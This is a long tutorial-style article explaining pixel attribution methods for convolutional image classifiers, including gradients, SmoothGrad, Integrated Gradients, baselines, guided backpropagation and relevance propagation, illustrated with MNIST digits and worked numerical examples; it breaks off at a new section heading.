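# Which pixels decided? Attribution maps for convolutional image classifiers, from handwritten digits to photographs

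## What does it mean to ask which pixels a digit classifier used?

An attribution map is an array of numbers the same size as an image. Each number scores how one pixel contributed to one decision a classifier made about that image. Researchers usually print the array as a heatmap, with red for pixels that counted towards a class and blue for pixels that counted against it. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) defines the task formally: given a network with inputs x₁, …, x_N and an output S_c for each class c, find N numbers that express what each input contributed to S_c. For an image, the inputs are the pixels. The narrower term *saliency map* refers to the map computed from the plain gradient of S_c. Fraunhofer HHI's public web demonstration, *Explaining Artificial Intelligence*, computes an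 attribution map for a digit that the visitor draws.

People want such maps because a neural network contains thousands or millions of adjustable numbers and no step that a person could read as a reason. Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017) argue in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that a doctor should be able to check a model's prediction before acting on it, and that engineers need to understand a system's weaknesses before they can fix them. They cite a model of pneumonia risk that rated asthma patients with heart problems as safer than healthy people. Doctors had watched those patients more closely, so fewer of them died, and the model had learned the correlation but not its cause. A model with this kind of fault can still do well on tests, as did a photograph classifier that recognised horses partly by a copyright tag. People also hope to learn from models that have found patterns in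 the data that nobody had noticed.

Users of these maps often say that the network "looks at" or "attends to" the highlighted pixels. This wording is loose, because every pixel enters the computation, including blank ones, and the map scores how each affected the result. "Attends to" also does not refer to the attention layers of transformers, which compute weights for mixing information from different parts of the input. A plain convolutional network has no attention layers. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), which concerns text models, treats attention weights and attribution scores as competing candidates for an explanation.

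### One digit through a small network

Handwritten digits suit this subject because anyone can judge which parts of an 8 should matter. MNIST, the standard collection, holds 70,000 greyscale images of single digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, each 28 by 28 pixels. Its makers took the digits from the handwriting of US census workers and American high-school students. They scaled each digit to fit a 20-by-20-pixel box and placed its centre of mass in the middle of the image, so the outer border is mostly blank. LeNet-5, an early success for convolutional networks from Yann LeCun and colleagues at AT&T Bell Labs, misread fewer than one digit in a hundred by 1998, and variants of it went into commercial use reading amounts on bank cheques, according to *LeNet*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning.

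A course at EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, uses a simple network of the same family. An image of an 8, for example, enters the network as 784 brightness values between 0 (blank background) and 1 (full ink).

The first layer has 16 filters, each a three-by-three grid of weights learned in training. The network lays the grid over a patch of the image, multiplies each pixel by the weight above it, adds up the nine products and a constant, and records the sum. It then moves the grid by one pixel and repeats the calculation. Once the grid has covered the whole image, the sums form a 28-by-28 array called a feature map. A filter with −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and +1 down the right gives a large sum along the left edge of a stroke, where blank background on the left meets ink on the right. In an evenly filled area, the products cancel out.

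Each feature map then passes through a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces every negative number with zero. Next, the network applies pooling, which divides the map into two-by-two blocks and keeps only the largest value in each. Pooling shrinks the map to 14 by 14 and makes the result less dependent on the exact position of a stroke.

A second round follows the same pattern with 32 filters, each covering all 16 maps. After ReLU and pooling there are 32 maps of 7 by 7, or 1,568 numbers. A fully connected layer computes 64 weighted sums of these numbers, another ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, and the last layer turns the 64 values into ten class scores, also called logits, one for each digit. The whole network has 105,866 weights and constants, about 95 per cent of them in the step from 1,568 numbers to 64.

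The scores can be any size and sign. A final formula, the softmax, turns them into probabilities:

p_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k)

If the 8 in the example gets a score of 6 for class "8", 4 for class "3" and 0 for every other class, the probabilities are about 87 per cent for "8", 12 per cent for "3" and 0.2 per cent for each of the others.

Attribution methods generally explain the class score before the softmax is applied. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines the function to explain this way. One good reason is that a drop in the score for "3" raises the probability of "8" even if the score for "8" stays the same, so a map of the probability mixes evidence about all ten digits.

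### What a gradient is

If we change the brightness of one pixel of the 8 by a tiny amount and hold the other 783 fixed, the score S₈ will change a little too. As the change in brightness shrinks toward zero, the ratio of the change in score to the change in brightness approaches the partial derivative ∂S₈/∂xᵢ. The list of all 784 partial derivatives is the gradient. A value of 3 at some pixel means 0.01 more brightness there would add about 0.03 to the score.

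One could estimate the gradient by changing each pixel slightly in turn, which would take 784 extra runs of the network. Backpropagation computes it exactly in a single backward pass. It uses the chain rule of calculus, by which the rates of change of successive steps multiply. Every step in the network has a simple rate. A weighted sum multiplies a change by the weight. A ReLU passes the change on as it is if its input was positive and blocks it if the input was negative. Pooling passes on a change in the largest of its four inputs, while small changes in the other three have no effect. Backpropagation starts at the score and works back layer by layer. Ancona and colleagues write the result as a sum over all paths from the pixel to the score, where each path contributes the product of the rates along it.

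Suppose a tiny network has one pixel x feeding two units, h₁ = ReLU(2x) and h₂ = ReLU(x − 0.5), and its score is 3h₁ + 5h₂. At x = 0.2 the first unit is on and the second is off. The path through h₁ contributes 2 × 1 × 3 = 6 and the path through h₂ contributes 1 × 0 × 5 = 0, so the gradient is their sum, 6. At x = 0.7 both units are on and the second path contributes 5, so the gradient is 11, although the weights are the same. A gradient therefore holds only very near the image where it was computed, and may be quite different a short distance away.

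Backpropagation is mainly used to train networks. The pass runs from a measure of the network's error back to its weights and gives the direction in which to adjust each one. For an attribution map, the weights stay fixed and the pass continues to the pixels. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) points out that a similar calculation in weather forecasting traces the sensitivity of a forecast back to the initial state of the atmosphere.

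### Sensitivity and contribution

Asking which pixels the network used may be a question about sensitivity or about contribution. Sensitivity is how much the score would change if a given pixel changed, and the gradient measures it. Contribution is how much of the score came from that pixel. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference with a car detector, where sensitivity concerns what would make the image more or less a car and contribution concerns what makes it a car.

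The pixels that would change the score can differ from the pixels the classifier based its decision on. Samek and colleagues discuss a photograph of a rooster with yellow flowers in front of part of its body. The flowers have high sensitivity because changing those pixels in the right way would reveal more of the rooster and raise the score. But yellow flowers are not evidence of a rooster, and the classifier based its decision on the red comb and wattle.

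We can see this numerically in a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels. For such a model, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, take a pixel's contribution to be its value times its weight, and its sensitivity to be the size of the weight alone (or the square of the weight, which ranks the pixels in the same order). Suppose an image has four pixels with values (1, 1, 0, 0) and the weights are (2, −1, 3, 0).

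| Pixel | Value | Weight | Contribution | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The score is 2 − 1 + 0 + 0 = 1. The third pixel has the greatest sensitivity, since filling it with ink would raise the score from 1 to 4, but it contributes nothing because it is blank. A sensitivity map would therefore be brightest at the third pixel, where a contribution map is empty. The second pixel counts against the class, so its contribution is negative, but the size of its weight does not show this.

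Ancona and colleagues give a version with money. A model predicts a person's capital in ten years as 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. Anyone deciding where to put the next dollar should choose the second. But if the person has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, $105,000 of the predicted $115,000 comes from the first. Both answers are correct, but the vocabulary makes it easy to mistake one for the other. The tutorial *Robust Explainability* (2021) calls a linear model's weights the contributions of its features, though by the definition above they are sensitivities.

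Measuring a pixel's contribution also requires a baseline, a reference image to compare against. Multiplying value by weight treats a blank pixel as "nothing there", so its baseline is the all-blank image. If the baseline is instead all ink (1, 1, 1, 1), the four-pixel model gives it a score of 4, and the contributions must account for a drop of 3 to the image's score. The entire drop comes from the third pixel, the only one with a nonzero weight whose value differs from the baseline. Changing only the baseline moves this pixel's contribution from nothing to the whole difference in score. Sarpong and Commey list the reference among five choices that underlie attribution methods, and their central claim is that no method is free of such assumptions.

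For a linear model, there is little disagreement about attribution once the baseline is chosen. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) derives the product of gradient and input for this case from a few plausible requirements, including that the contributions add up to the difference in score from the baseline. Adding a ReLU can make the contributions ambiguous. Suppose the score is ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) and both pixels are 1, so the score is 1. Erasing either pixel drops the score to 0, so each seems to contribute the whole score, and the two contributions add up to 2. To make them add up to 1, a method needs a rule for dividing the credit, which the network does not supply. Much of the disagreement between attribution methods comes from their different rules.

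### Why an 8, or why an 8 rather than a 3?

A digit classifier produces ten scores, and each has its own map. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, computed pixel contributions to several classes from the same MNIST images. Their networks were fully connected rather than convolutional, and they scaled the pixels from −1 for background to 1 for ink so that blank areas could also count as evidence. In images of a 3, the middle horizontal stroke counted for both "3" and "8", while the blank area on the left, where an 8's loops would close, counted for "3" and against "8". In a 4, the gap at the top was strong evidence for "4" and counted against "9", which would have a stroke there.

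To test whether the scores on blank pixels were an artefact of the method, the same researchers turned the highest-scoring blank pixels into ink. The networks' score for the true digit fell fast, and the threes turned into eights. For these networks, at least, the absence of ink in particular places helped decide the class.

The question "why an 8?" therefore differs from "why an 8 rather than a 3?". The second concerns the difference S₈ − S₃, which alone determines the ratio of the two digits' probabilities under the softmax formula. In the earlier example the difference was 6 − 4 = 2, and exp(2) is about 7.4, the ratio of 87 per cent to 12. Suppose now that the middle stroke of the 8 contributes 2 to both scores, while the strokes that close the loops on the left contribute 1.5 to "8" and −1 to "3". In a map for "8" alone, the middle stroke is the strongest feature. In a map of the difference,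 it disappears because 2 − 2 = 0, while the left-hand strokes contribute 1.5 − (−1) = 2.5. A reader who does not know which map is shown can easily conclude, wrongly, that the classifier ignores the middle stroke or that this stroke distinguishes an 8 from a 3.

### One decision, not the general rule

In the four-pixel model, the weights (2, −1, 3, 0) are the complete rule and apply to every image, while the contributions (2, −1, 0, 0) are specific to one image. For the image (0, 0, 1, 0), the third pixel accounts for the entire score, though it contributed nothing in the earlier image. In a convolutional network, the sensitivities also change from image to image, because each image activates a different set of ReLUs.

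Bach and colleagues accordingly set out to find the contributing pixels "separately for each image". Their experiments on MNIST also gave a hint of how much individual handwriting matters. They took images of the same digit and reversed the highest-scoring pixels, a few at a time, until the network changed its answer. Two sevens could end up in different classes, and so could two eights, depending on how the writer had formed the digit. (Ancona and colleagues use the words "local" and "global" for sensitivity and contribution. Elsewhere in the field "local" usually means that an explanation concerns a single decision, and on that usage both are local.)

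One way to study the classifier's general rule is activation maximisation, which Montavon and colleagues describe as a search for the input that produces the strongest response for a class. The result is a prototype, a sort of ideal 8, that doesn't depend on any particular image. On MNIST the network classified all of their prototypes with full certainty, but the prototypes looked like real digits only when the search included a second model of what digits look like, so some of the realism came from outside the classifier. A prototype also doesn't explain why the network classified a particular scrawl as an 8. Another way to study the general rule is to compute maps for many images and look for what they have in common. This is an inference from a sample, so if the network relies on some feature only in a few unusual images, a thousand maps of ordinary eights may well not show it.

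## What does the gradient tell us about each pixel?

The gradient of a class score holds one number for each pixel, so anyone who prints it as an image has an attribution map. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, did this with a network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large public collection. The score of a convolutional network is not a fixed weighted sum of the pixels, as a linear classifier's is, but very near one particular image I₀ it behaves like one:

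S_c(I) ≈ w · I + b, with w = ∂S_c/∂I at I₀

Here w · I is the sum of each pixel times its weight, and the weights are the entries of the gradient. The saliency map is the size of each weight, without its sign:

M_ij = |∂S_c/∂x_ij|

where i and j are the pixel's row and column. To compute the map, one runs the image forward through the network, picks a class, and runs backpropagation from that class score down to the pixels. A colour photograph has three derivatives at each pixel, for red, green and blue, and Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest in size.

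Simonyan and colleagues expected the bright pixels of the map to lie on the object, and they entered the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, in which the task is to draw a box around the object. They took the brightest 5 per cent of pixels as a sample of the object's colours, used a standard segmentation program to fill out the region, and drew a box around the result. Their error rate was 46.4 per cent, compared with 29.9 per cent for the winning system, which, unlike theirs, was trained on object locations. The gradient therefore carries information about where the object is. The result is weaker evidence about single pixels, because the segmentation step masked their errors.

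Dropping the sign suits photographs better than digits. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that a ball can be dark on a bright background or bright on a dark one, so the sign of the derivative depends on the setting. In MNIST, ink is always bright, so a positive derivative means that more ink at that pixel would raise the class score, and a negative one means that it would lower it. For a 3, a signed map can show that ink in the gap on the left would lower the score for "3", while the saliency map shows only that the score is sensitive to the gap.

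### Multiplying by the input

The saliency map measures sensitivity. A simple way to get closer to contribution is to multiply each derivative by the pixel's value:

x_i × ∂S_c/∂x_i

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) calls multiplying each pixel's gradient by its value a reasonable starting point, because people who work with linear models already inspect the products of weight and value. For the four-pixel classifier, this gives (2, −1, 0, 0), the contributions found earlier. In a ReLU network, it gives the same result as the simplest rule of relevance propagation.

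If the network isn't linear, the products may not add up to the score. The tiny network described earlier has one pixel x and the score 3 × ReLU(2x) + 5 × ReLU(x − 0.5). At x = 0.7 the score is 4.2 + 1 = 5.2 and the gradient is 11, so gradient times input gives 7.7. This is more than the score because the gradient is only 6 when x is between 0 and 0.5.

Multiplying by the input also makes maps look crisper, but Smilkov and colleagues warn that the crispness may come from the image. An edge in the picture produces an edge in the product even where the gradient has none. The effect is extreme on MNIST, where every blank pixel has the value 0. The product is also 0 there, so the map can highlight only the strokes and will look like the digit whatever the network has learned.

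### Why the maps look noisy

A raw gradient map of a photograph usually shows scattered bright dots, loosely clustered around the object. The network may depend on those scattered pixels, but Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the derivatives fluctuate with tiny changes to the image and that much of the scatter is meaningless. They changed a photograph in small steps into a copy with very faint noise added. The two versions looked the same to a person, and the network classified every image along the way correctly. Yet the derivatives at a single pixel, relative to the largest value in the whole gradient, changed sharply from step to step.

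ReLUs can make the gradient jump when the input changes slightly. In the tiny network, the gradient is 6 at x = 0.49 and 11 at x = 0.51. The digit network from the EPFL course applies 18,880 ReLUs to each image, so a slight change in the handwriting may switch many of them on or off.

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the image:

M̂_c(x) = (1/n) × Σ_k M_c(x + ε_k)

Each ε_k is a fresh sample of Gaussian noise, and n is the number of copies. Smilkov and colleagues got the clearest maps when the standard deviation of the noise was 10 to 20 per cent of the range from the darkest to the brightest pixel, and saw little change beyond 50 copies. In the tiny network, averaging over noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 changes the scores of the two nearly identical inputs from 6 and 11 to about 8.3 and 8.7.

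Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 random images by eye and found SmoothGrad's maps consistently more coherent than plain gradients, but they had no correct maps to compare them with. They call their explanation of the noise a conjecture. SmoothGrad also measures something slightly different from the plain gradient, because it averages the sensitivity over a neighbourhood of images around the original.

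Some of those neighbours are not valid images. *AdaptGrad* (2024) estimates that up to 12.6 per cent of the noise that remains after smoothing comes from samples whose pixel values fall outside the permitted range. Digits should be especially prone to this problem. Most of their pixels are at or near 0 (no ink) or 1 (full ink), so roughly half the noise pushes them below 0 or above 1, to values that did not appear in training.

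### When the score has stopped rising

Averaging nearby gradients does not help if they are all zero. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one input and one ReLU:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

At x = 0 the output is 1 − 1 = 0. It rises in step with x until x = 1, where the ReLU switches off, and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the output is therefore 1, and x must be responsible for the whole rise because there is no other input. But the function is flat there, so the gradient is 0, and gradient times input is 2 × 0 = 0. SmoothGrad hardly does better, because with a noise level of 0.3, fewer than one noisy copy in a thousand would land on the slope.

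This flattening is called saturation, and it also occurs in large networks. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) follows the output of Inception V4, a photograph classifier, as an image brightens from black. The score for the correct class climbs early and then levels off, so the gradient at the finished image is measured where the score is nearly flat. Similarly, slightly more or less ink in the middle stroke of a heavily inked 8 might barely change the score, even if the score depended on the stroke being there.

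### Adding up the gradients along the way

Integrated Gradients, the method Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, measures the gradient along the entire climb. We choose a baseline x′, such as an all-black image, and move from it to the actual image x in a straight line:

x′ + α(x − x′), with α running from 0 to 1

For a digit on a black background, the image at α = 0.5 is the same digit at half brightness. Along this line, pixel i changes at the rate x_i − x′_i. By the chain rule, the network's output F then changes at the rate

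dF/dα = Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) × ∂F/∂x_i

If we integrate both sides from α = 0 to α = 1, the left side becomes the total change, F(x) − F(x′). The right side is a sum with one term for each pixel, and that term is the pixel's attribution:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

The integral is the pixel's average gradient along the line, so the formula multiplies the change in the pixel's value by the average change in output per unit. In the example, x moves from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so its average is 1/2 and the attribution is 2 × 1/2 = 1, the whole rise in the output. The formula also corrects the tiny network's total. Between 0 and 0.7, the gradient is 6 over a distance of 0.5 and 11 over a distance of 0.2, so the total is 6 × 0.5 + 11 × 0.2 = 5.2, which equals the score.

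A program replaces the integral with a sum over equally spaced points. With five points the example gives 0.8 instead of 1, and with 25 it gives 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5 per cent of the exact value. Each point needs its own backward pass, so the map takes 20 to 300 times as much computation as a saliency map.

### What the axioms buy

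When a map looks odd, the cause may be the network or the attribution method. Sundararajan and colleagues could not find an experiment that reliably distinguished these causes, so they wrote down properties that any good method should have and looked for a method that had them.

Completeness requires the attributions to add up to F(x) − F(x′), and Integrated Gradients satisfies this by construction. The attributions are therefore in the same units as the model's output. If the score for "8" is 6 higher for the image than for the baseline, and the attributions for the pixels of the middle stroke total 2, the stroke accounts for a third of the rise. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) also argues that completeness gives an attribution's size and sign their meaning. Completeness can also be used to check the arithmetic, because if the total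 doesn't match the difference in output, the program used too few points to approximate the integral.

The second axiom is confusingly called sensitivity, but it is a requirement on attribution methods and does not refer to how sensitive a score is to a pixel. If the image and the baseline differ in only one pixel and produce different outputs, that pixel must get a nonzero attribution. This rules out the failure under saturation. Sensitivity follows from completeness, because the one pixel that differs must account for the entire difference in output.

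Implementation invariance requires two networks that give the same output for every input to get the same attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues offer this pair:

ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The two networks always give the same output, although the constant 1 enters at a different step in each. At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, with zeros as the baseline, Integrated Gradients assigns 1.5 to x₁ and −0.5 to x₂ in both networks. Relevance propagation assigns different values in the two networks, as does DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input. If a method is invariant, its maps for two networks can differ only when the networks compute different functions. It is less clear whether this property is always desirable. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) takes it as given but allows that a method could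 depend on the implementation.

These axioms allow more than one method, because any path from the baseline to the image satisfies them. In the earlier example of ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) with both pixels at 1, the straight line gives each pixel half the credit. If we brighten the first pixel fully before the second, the first gets 0 and the second gets 1. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line as the only single path that guarantees equal scores for two pixels that play the same role and have the same values. They concede that an average over several paths can also guarantee this. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with zeros as the baseline, the straight line gives x₁ all the credit, while an average over the orders in which the inputs can change splits the credit equally. They call a preference between these results "somewhat subjective".

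Later proofs derive the straight-line method from other sets of axioms. Sarpong and Commey accept that this strengthens the case for the method, but note that each proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. The straight line also has practical drawbacks. It brightens all pixels at the same rate, and *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) obtained less noise outside the object in a photograph of a flower pot by brightening the least important pixels first.

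### The gap in a 3

The axioms don't determine the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image for object recognition, because it contains no objects and the network's output for it is near zero. The second reason is weaker for a classifier of ten digits. Its ten probabilities for a black image must add up to 1, so at least one digit gets 10 per cent or more.

A more serious problem is that the first factor of the formula, x_i − x′_i, is 0 for any pixel that matches the baseline, whatever the gradient there. With a black baseline, every blank pixel of a digit scores exactly zero, including those in the gap that separates a 3 from an 8. Yet in Bach and colleagues' test, filling in such blank areas was enough to turn threes into eights. In photographs, the black parts of a killer whale stay dark in the attribution map for the same reason. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature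 Attribution Baselines* observes that this is partly by design, because a method should not credit missing features. But the missing ink in a 3 is itself a feature that distinguishes it from an 8.

Suppose the score for "3" depends on three pixels: one in the middle stroke with weight 2, one in the gap with weight −2, and one in a corner with weight −1. In an image of a 3, their values are 1, 0 and 0, so the score is 2. Integrated Gradients gives the following attributions.

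| Baseline | Baseline values | Stroke | Gap | Corner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| White | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Mid-grey | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| A similar 8 | 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Average training digit | 0.7, 0.4, 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.4 |

Every row satisfies completeness, because each total is the difference between the image's score and that baseline's score. With the white baseline, the gap receives attribution but inked pixels, including the middle stroke, receive none. With the grey baseline, the gap and the stroke both receive attribution, but so does the empty corner, which looks the same in a 3 and an 8.

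The row with a similar 8 isolates the gap, so it suits the question "why a 3 rather than an 8?". *GANMEX*, which argues that researchers usually treat the baseline as an afterthought, uses this kind of baseline. Its baseline is a realistic image of the other class that resembles the original, produced by a generative network. This requires training a second network, whose faults can affect the map.

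*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* examines several other baselines. One is the valid image farthest from the original. No pixel can match this baseline, but for a digit it is roughly the photographic negative, which is a poor representation of missing information. Another is a blurred copy, which favours pixels that differ from their neighbours. The middle of a wide gap would get little credit because it stays nearly black after blurring. Random noise favours no colour on average, but in any one sample some pixels will match the image by chance and drop out of the map.

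### Averaging over baselines

The natural cure for chance matches is to average over many baselines. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, use the training images themselves, in a method they call expected gradients:

EG_i = average over x′ and α of (x_i − x′_i) × ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i

For each sample, the program draws one training image x′ and one random position α on the line from x′ to the image, so a single sum approximates both averages. The gap in a 3 now gets credit from every training digit that has ink there. The attributions add up to the difference between the output for this image and the average output over the training set. Erion and colleagues applied the method to an MNIST network they had trained to produce smooth maps, and the top of a 4 stood out. Bach and colleagues had found that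 the gap there helps distinguish a 4 from a 9.

Expected gradients needs more samples than Integrated Gradients to reach the same accuracy, because it must cover many baselines as well as many points on each line. The extra computation is a bigger problem for people who use attributions during training to steer what a network learns. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) measured 1.12 seconds per training step for expected gradients with 32 baselines, against 0.0086 seconds for a faster method, along with 3.46 times the memory. Erion and colleagues reply that one baseline per step is enough in training, since the errors average out over many steps, but an accurate map of a single image still needs many samples.

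Expected gradients can also err in the opposite direction from the black baseline, often overestimating irrelevant background, according to *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023). A background pixel that differs from most training images has a large first factor, so even a small gradient there can produce a visible score. The problem is mild in MNIST, where the border is blank in nearly every digit and still scores about zero, but photographs have no such common background. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* does not name a best baseline, and the three-pixel example suggests this is because each baseline makes a different comparison. Someone who wants to know what makes a 3 differ from an empty page should not use the same baseline as someone who wants to know what makes it differ from an 8.

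### Changing the backward pass

Deconvolution and guided backpropagation do without a baseline. They alter backpropagation itself, and their maps are often much sharper than the plain gradient's.

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, developed deconvolution to see which pattern in an image had excited a particular unit inside a network. During the forward pass, they recorded which position in each pooling block held the largest value. They then set all other activations in the chosen unit's layer to zero and worked backwards. At each layer they put the values back in the recorded positions, replaced negative numbers with zero, and applied flipped versions of the layer's filters. The resulting pictures exposed flaws in the first two layers of a leading ImageNet network, and Zeiler and Fergus improved its accuracy by shrinking the first filters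 from 11 to 7 pixels across and moving them in smaller steps.

Simonyan and colleagues showed that deconvolution is the same as ordinary backpropagation except at the ReLUs. Backpropagation passes the gradient through a ReLU only if the ReLU's input was positive in the forward pass. Deconvolution instead passes the backward signal only if the signal itself is positive. In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) built networks without pooling layers, which left no positions to record. They introduced a variant called guided backpropagation, which works for more kinds of network and passes the signal only if both the signal and the ReLU's input are positive.

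| Input to the ReLU | Signal arriving from above | Gradient passes on | Deconvolution passes on | Guided backpropagation passes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second row shows how both altered methods discard evidence against a class. In the network ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) at (3, 1), increasing x₂ lowers the output, and the gradient with respect to x₂ is −1. The signal that reaches the ReLU of x₂ is therefore negative, and both methods block it. As Sundararajan and colleagues point out, x₂ gets zero for every possible input, so these methods break the sensitivity axiom.

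Guided backpropagation maps also look clean partly because the method blocks negative signals. *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) explains that a pixel shows up only if at least one path from it to the output has every ReLU on and every derivative positive. Many pixels have no such path, so they stay blank.

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, found a more troubling reason. A first-layer filter is active on a patch of the image only if its weights match the patch to some degree. Guided backpropagation adds up the active filters using only positive multipliers, so their shared match with the patch accumulates while their differences largely cancel out, and the sum resembles the patch. The plain gradient uses both positive and negative multipliers, so the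 shared part cancels too. Nie and colleagues proved that in an untrained three-layer network with random weights and enough filters, guided backpropagation approximately reproduces the input image, whichever class is chosen. Deconvolution behaves similarly when the network has max-pooling, because the recorded positions of the maxima carry information about the image.

The proof concerns random weights, but Nie and colleagues saw the same pattern in VGG-16, a trained photograph classifier. For a picture of a tabby cat, switching to another class changed the saliency map greatly but left the maps from deconvolution and guided backpropagation almost the same. Guided backpropagation also does badly when experimenters scramble a trained network's weights. Its maps for "8" and "3" may therefore look nearly identical when the input is a digit. Their crisp outlines come from the image and don't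 help explain why the network chose one digit over the other.

### Which of these methods are still in use

Gradient methods are still in use. In *What Pixels Are Enough?*, Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) write that most existing visual explanation methods rely on gradients, and their representative examples include saliency maps, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) uses the plain gradient, gradient times input, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and expected gradients as test cases. Researchers also continue to revise the path used in Integrated Gradients, as in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026).

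The plain gradient is now used largely as a reference point for newer methods. *Playing the network backward* (2026) compares it with other methods on measures including the pointing game, which checks whether a map's highest-scoring pixel lies on the object. The plain gradient scored 0.556, Integrated Gradients with a black baseline scored 0.635, and SmoothGrad scored 0.789. The last two used settings chosen for localisation. These results favour smoothing only for finding the object, and the network may not have relied on the object to classify the image.

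Deconvolution is also still in use. *Feature salience* (2026) runs it alongside Integrated Gradients from Captum, a public software library. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) says that deconvolution and guided backpropagation produce relatively high-resolution maps, but repeats the criticism that they fail the sensitivity axiom.

Arrighi, Belloni and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning* that Grad-CAM is now the most used tool for convolutional networks. Grad-CAM scores coarse regions using a late layer of the network. They chose it for their experiments partly because pixel-level methods react strongly to edges and fine texture that have no meaning for the class. Trędowicz and colleagues argue that a pixel can have a large gradient even when the same information is present elsewhere in the image,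 so a map of sensitive pixels does not identify a set of pixels that would be enough for the network to reach the same answer.

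## How does relevance propagation divide a class score among the pixels?

Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the class score among the pixels. If the score for the digit 8 is 6, the pixels' shares should add up to 6. Bach and colleagues introduced the method in 2015, and researchers later used it to find that a horse classifier was relying on a copyright tag.

The share that a unit or a pixel receives is its relevance. The backward pass starts by giving the whole class score to the output unit for that class. This unit divides its relevance among the units that feed it, those units divide what they have received among the units below them, and so on down to the pixels. A unit that feeds several others adds up what comes back from each. The total should stay the same in every layer:

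S_c = … = Σ_j R_j = Σ_i R_i = … = Σ_pixels R

Bach and colleagues call this conservation. It doesn't determine how a unit should divide its relevance, so the method also needs a rule for that. The whole process takes about as much computation as a single backward pass, far less than Integrated Gradients.

### The basic rule

In the forward pass, unit i sends unit j the amount z_ij = a_i × w_ij, its activation times the weight of the connection. Unit j adds up these amounts and its own constant to get z_j. The basic rule divides the relevance of unit j in the same proportions:

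R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / z_j) × R_j

We can work this out by hand for a network with inputs x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) = 3

h₂ = ReLU(2x₁ − 0.5x₂) = 1

S = h₁ + 2h₂ = 5

The output received 3 from h₁ and 2 from h₂, so h₁ has relevance 3 and h₂ has relevance 2. Unit h₁ received 1 from x₁ and 2 from x₂, and it returns the same amounts. Unit h₂ received 2 from x₁ and −1 from x₂, which add up to 1. Its relevance is 2, so it returns 2 × 2/1 = 4 to x₁ and 2 × (−1)/1 = −2 to x₂. The relevance of x₁ is 1 + 4 = 5, and that of x₂ is 2 − 2 = 0.

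Gradient times input gives the same answer. The gradient is 1 + 2 × 2 = 5 for x₁ and 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0 for x₂, and multiplying by the inputs gives 5 and 0. The two methods agree in any ReLU network because the activation of an active unit j equals z_j. If the relevance of unit j is its activation times the gradient of the score at that unit, the activation cancels the z_j in the rule's denominator. Unit i then receives its own activation times its gradient, and the same argument applies to the layer below.

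Constants can break conservation. In the earlier example of ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) with both inputs at 1, the basic rule gives each input the whole score of 1. Bach and colleagues suggest distributing the constant's share over the inputs as well. Splitting the −1 equally leaves each input with 0.5.

### Evidence against a digit

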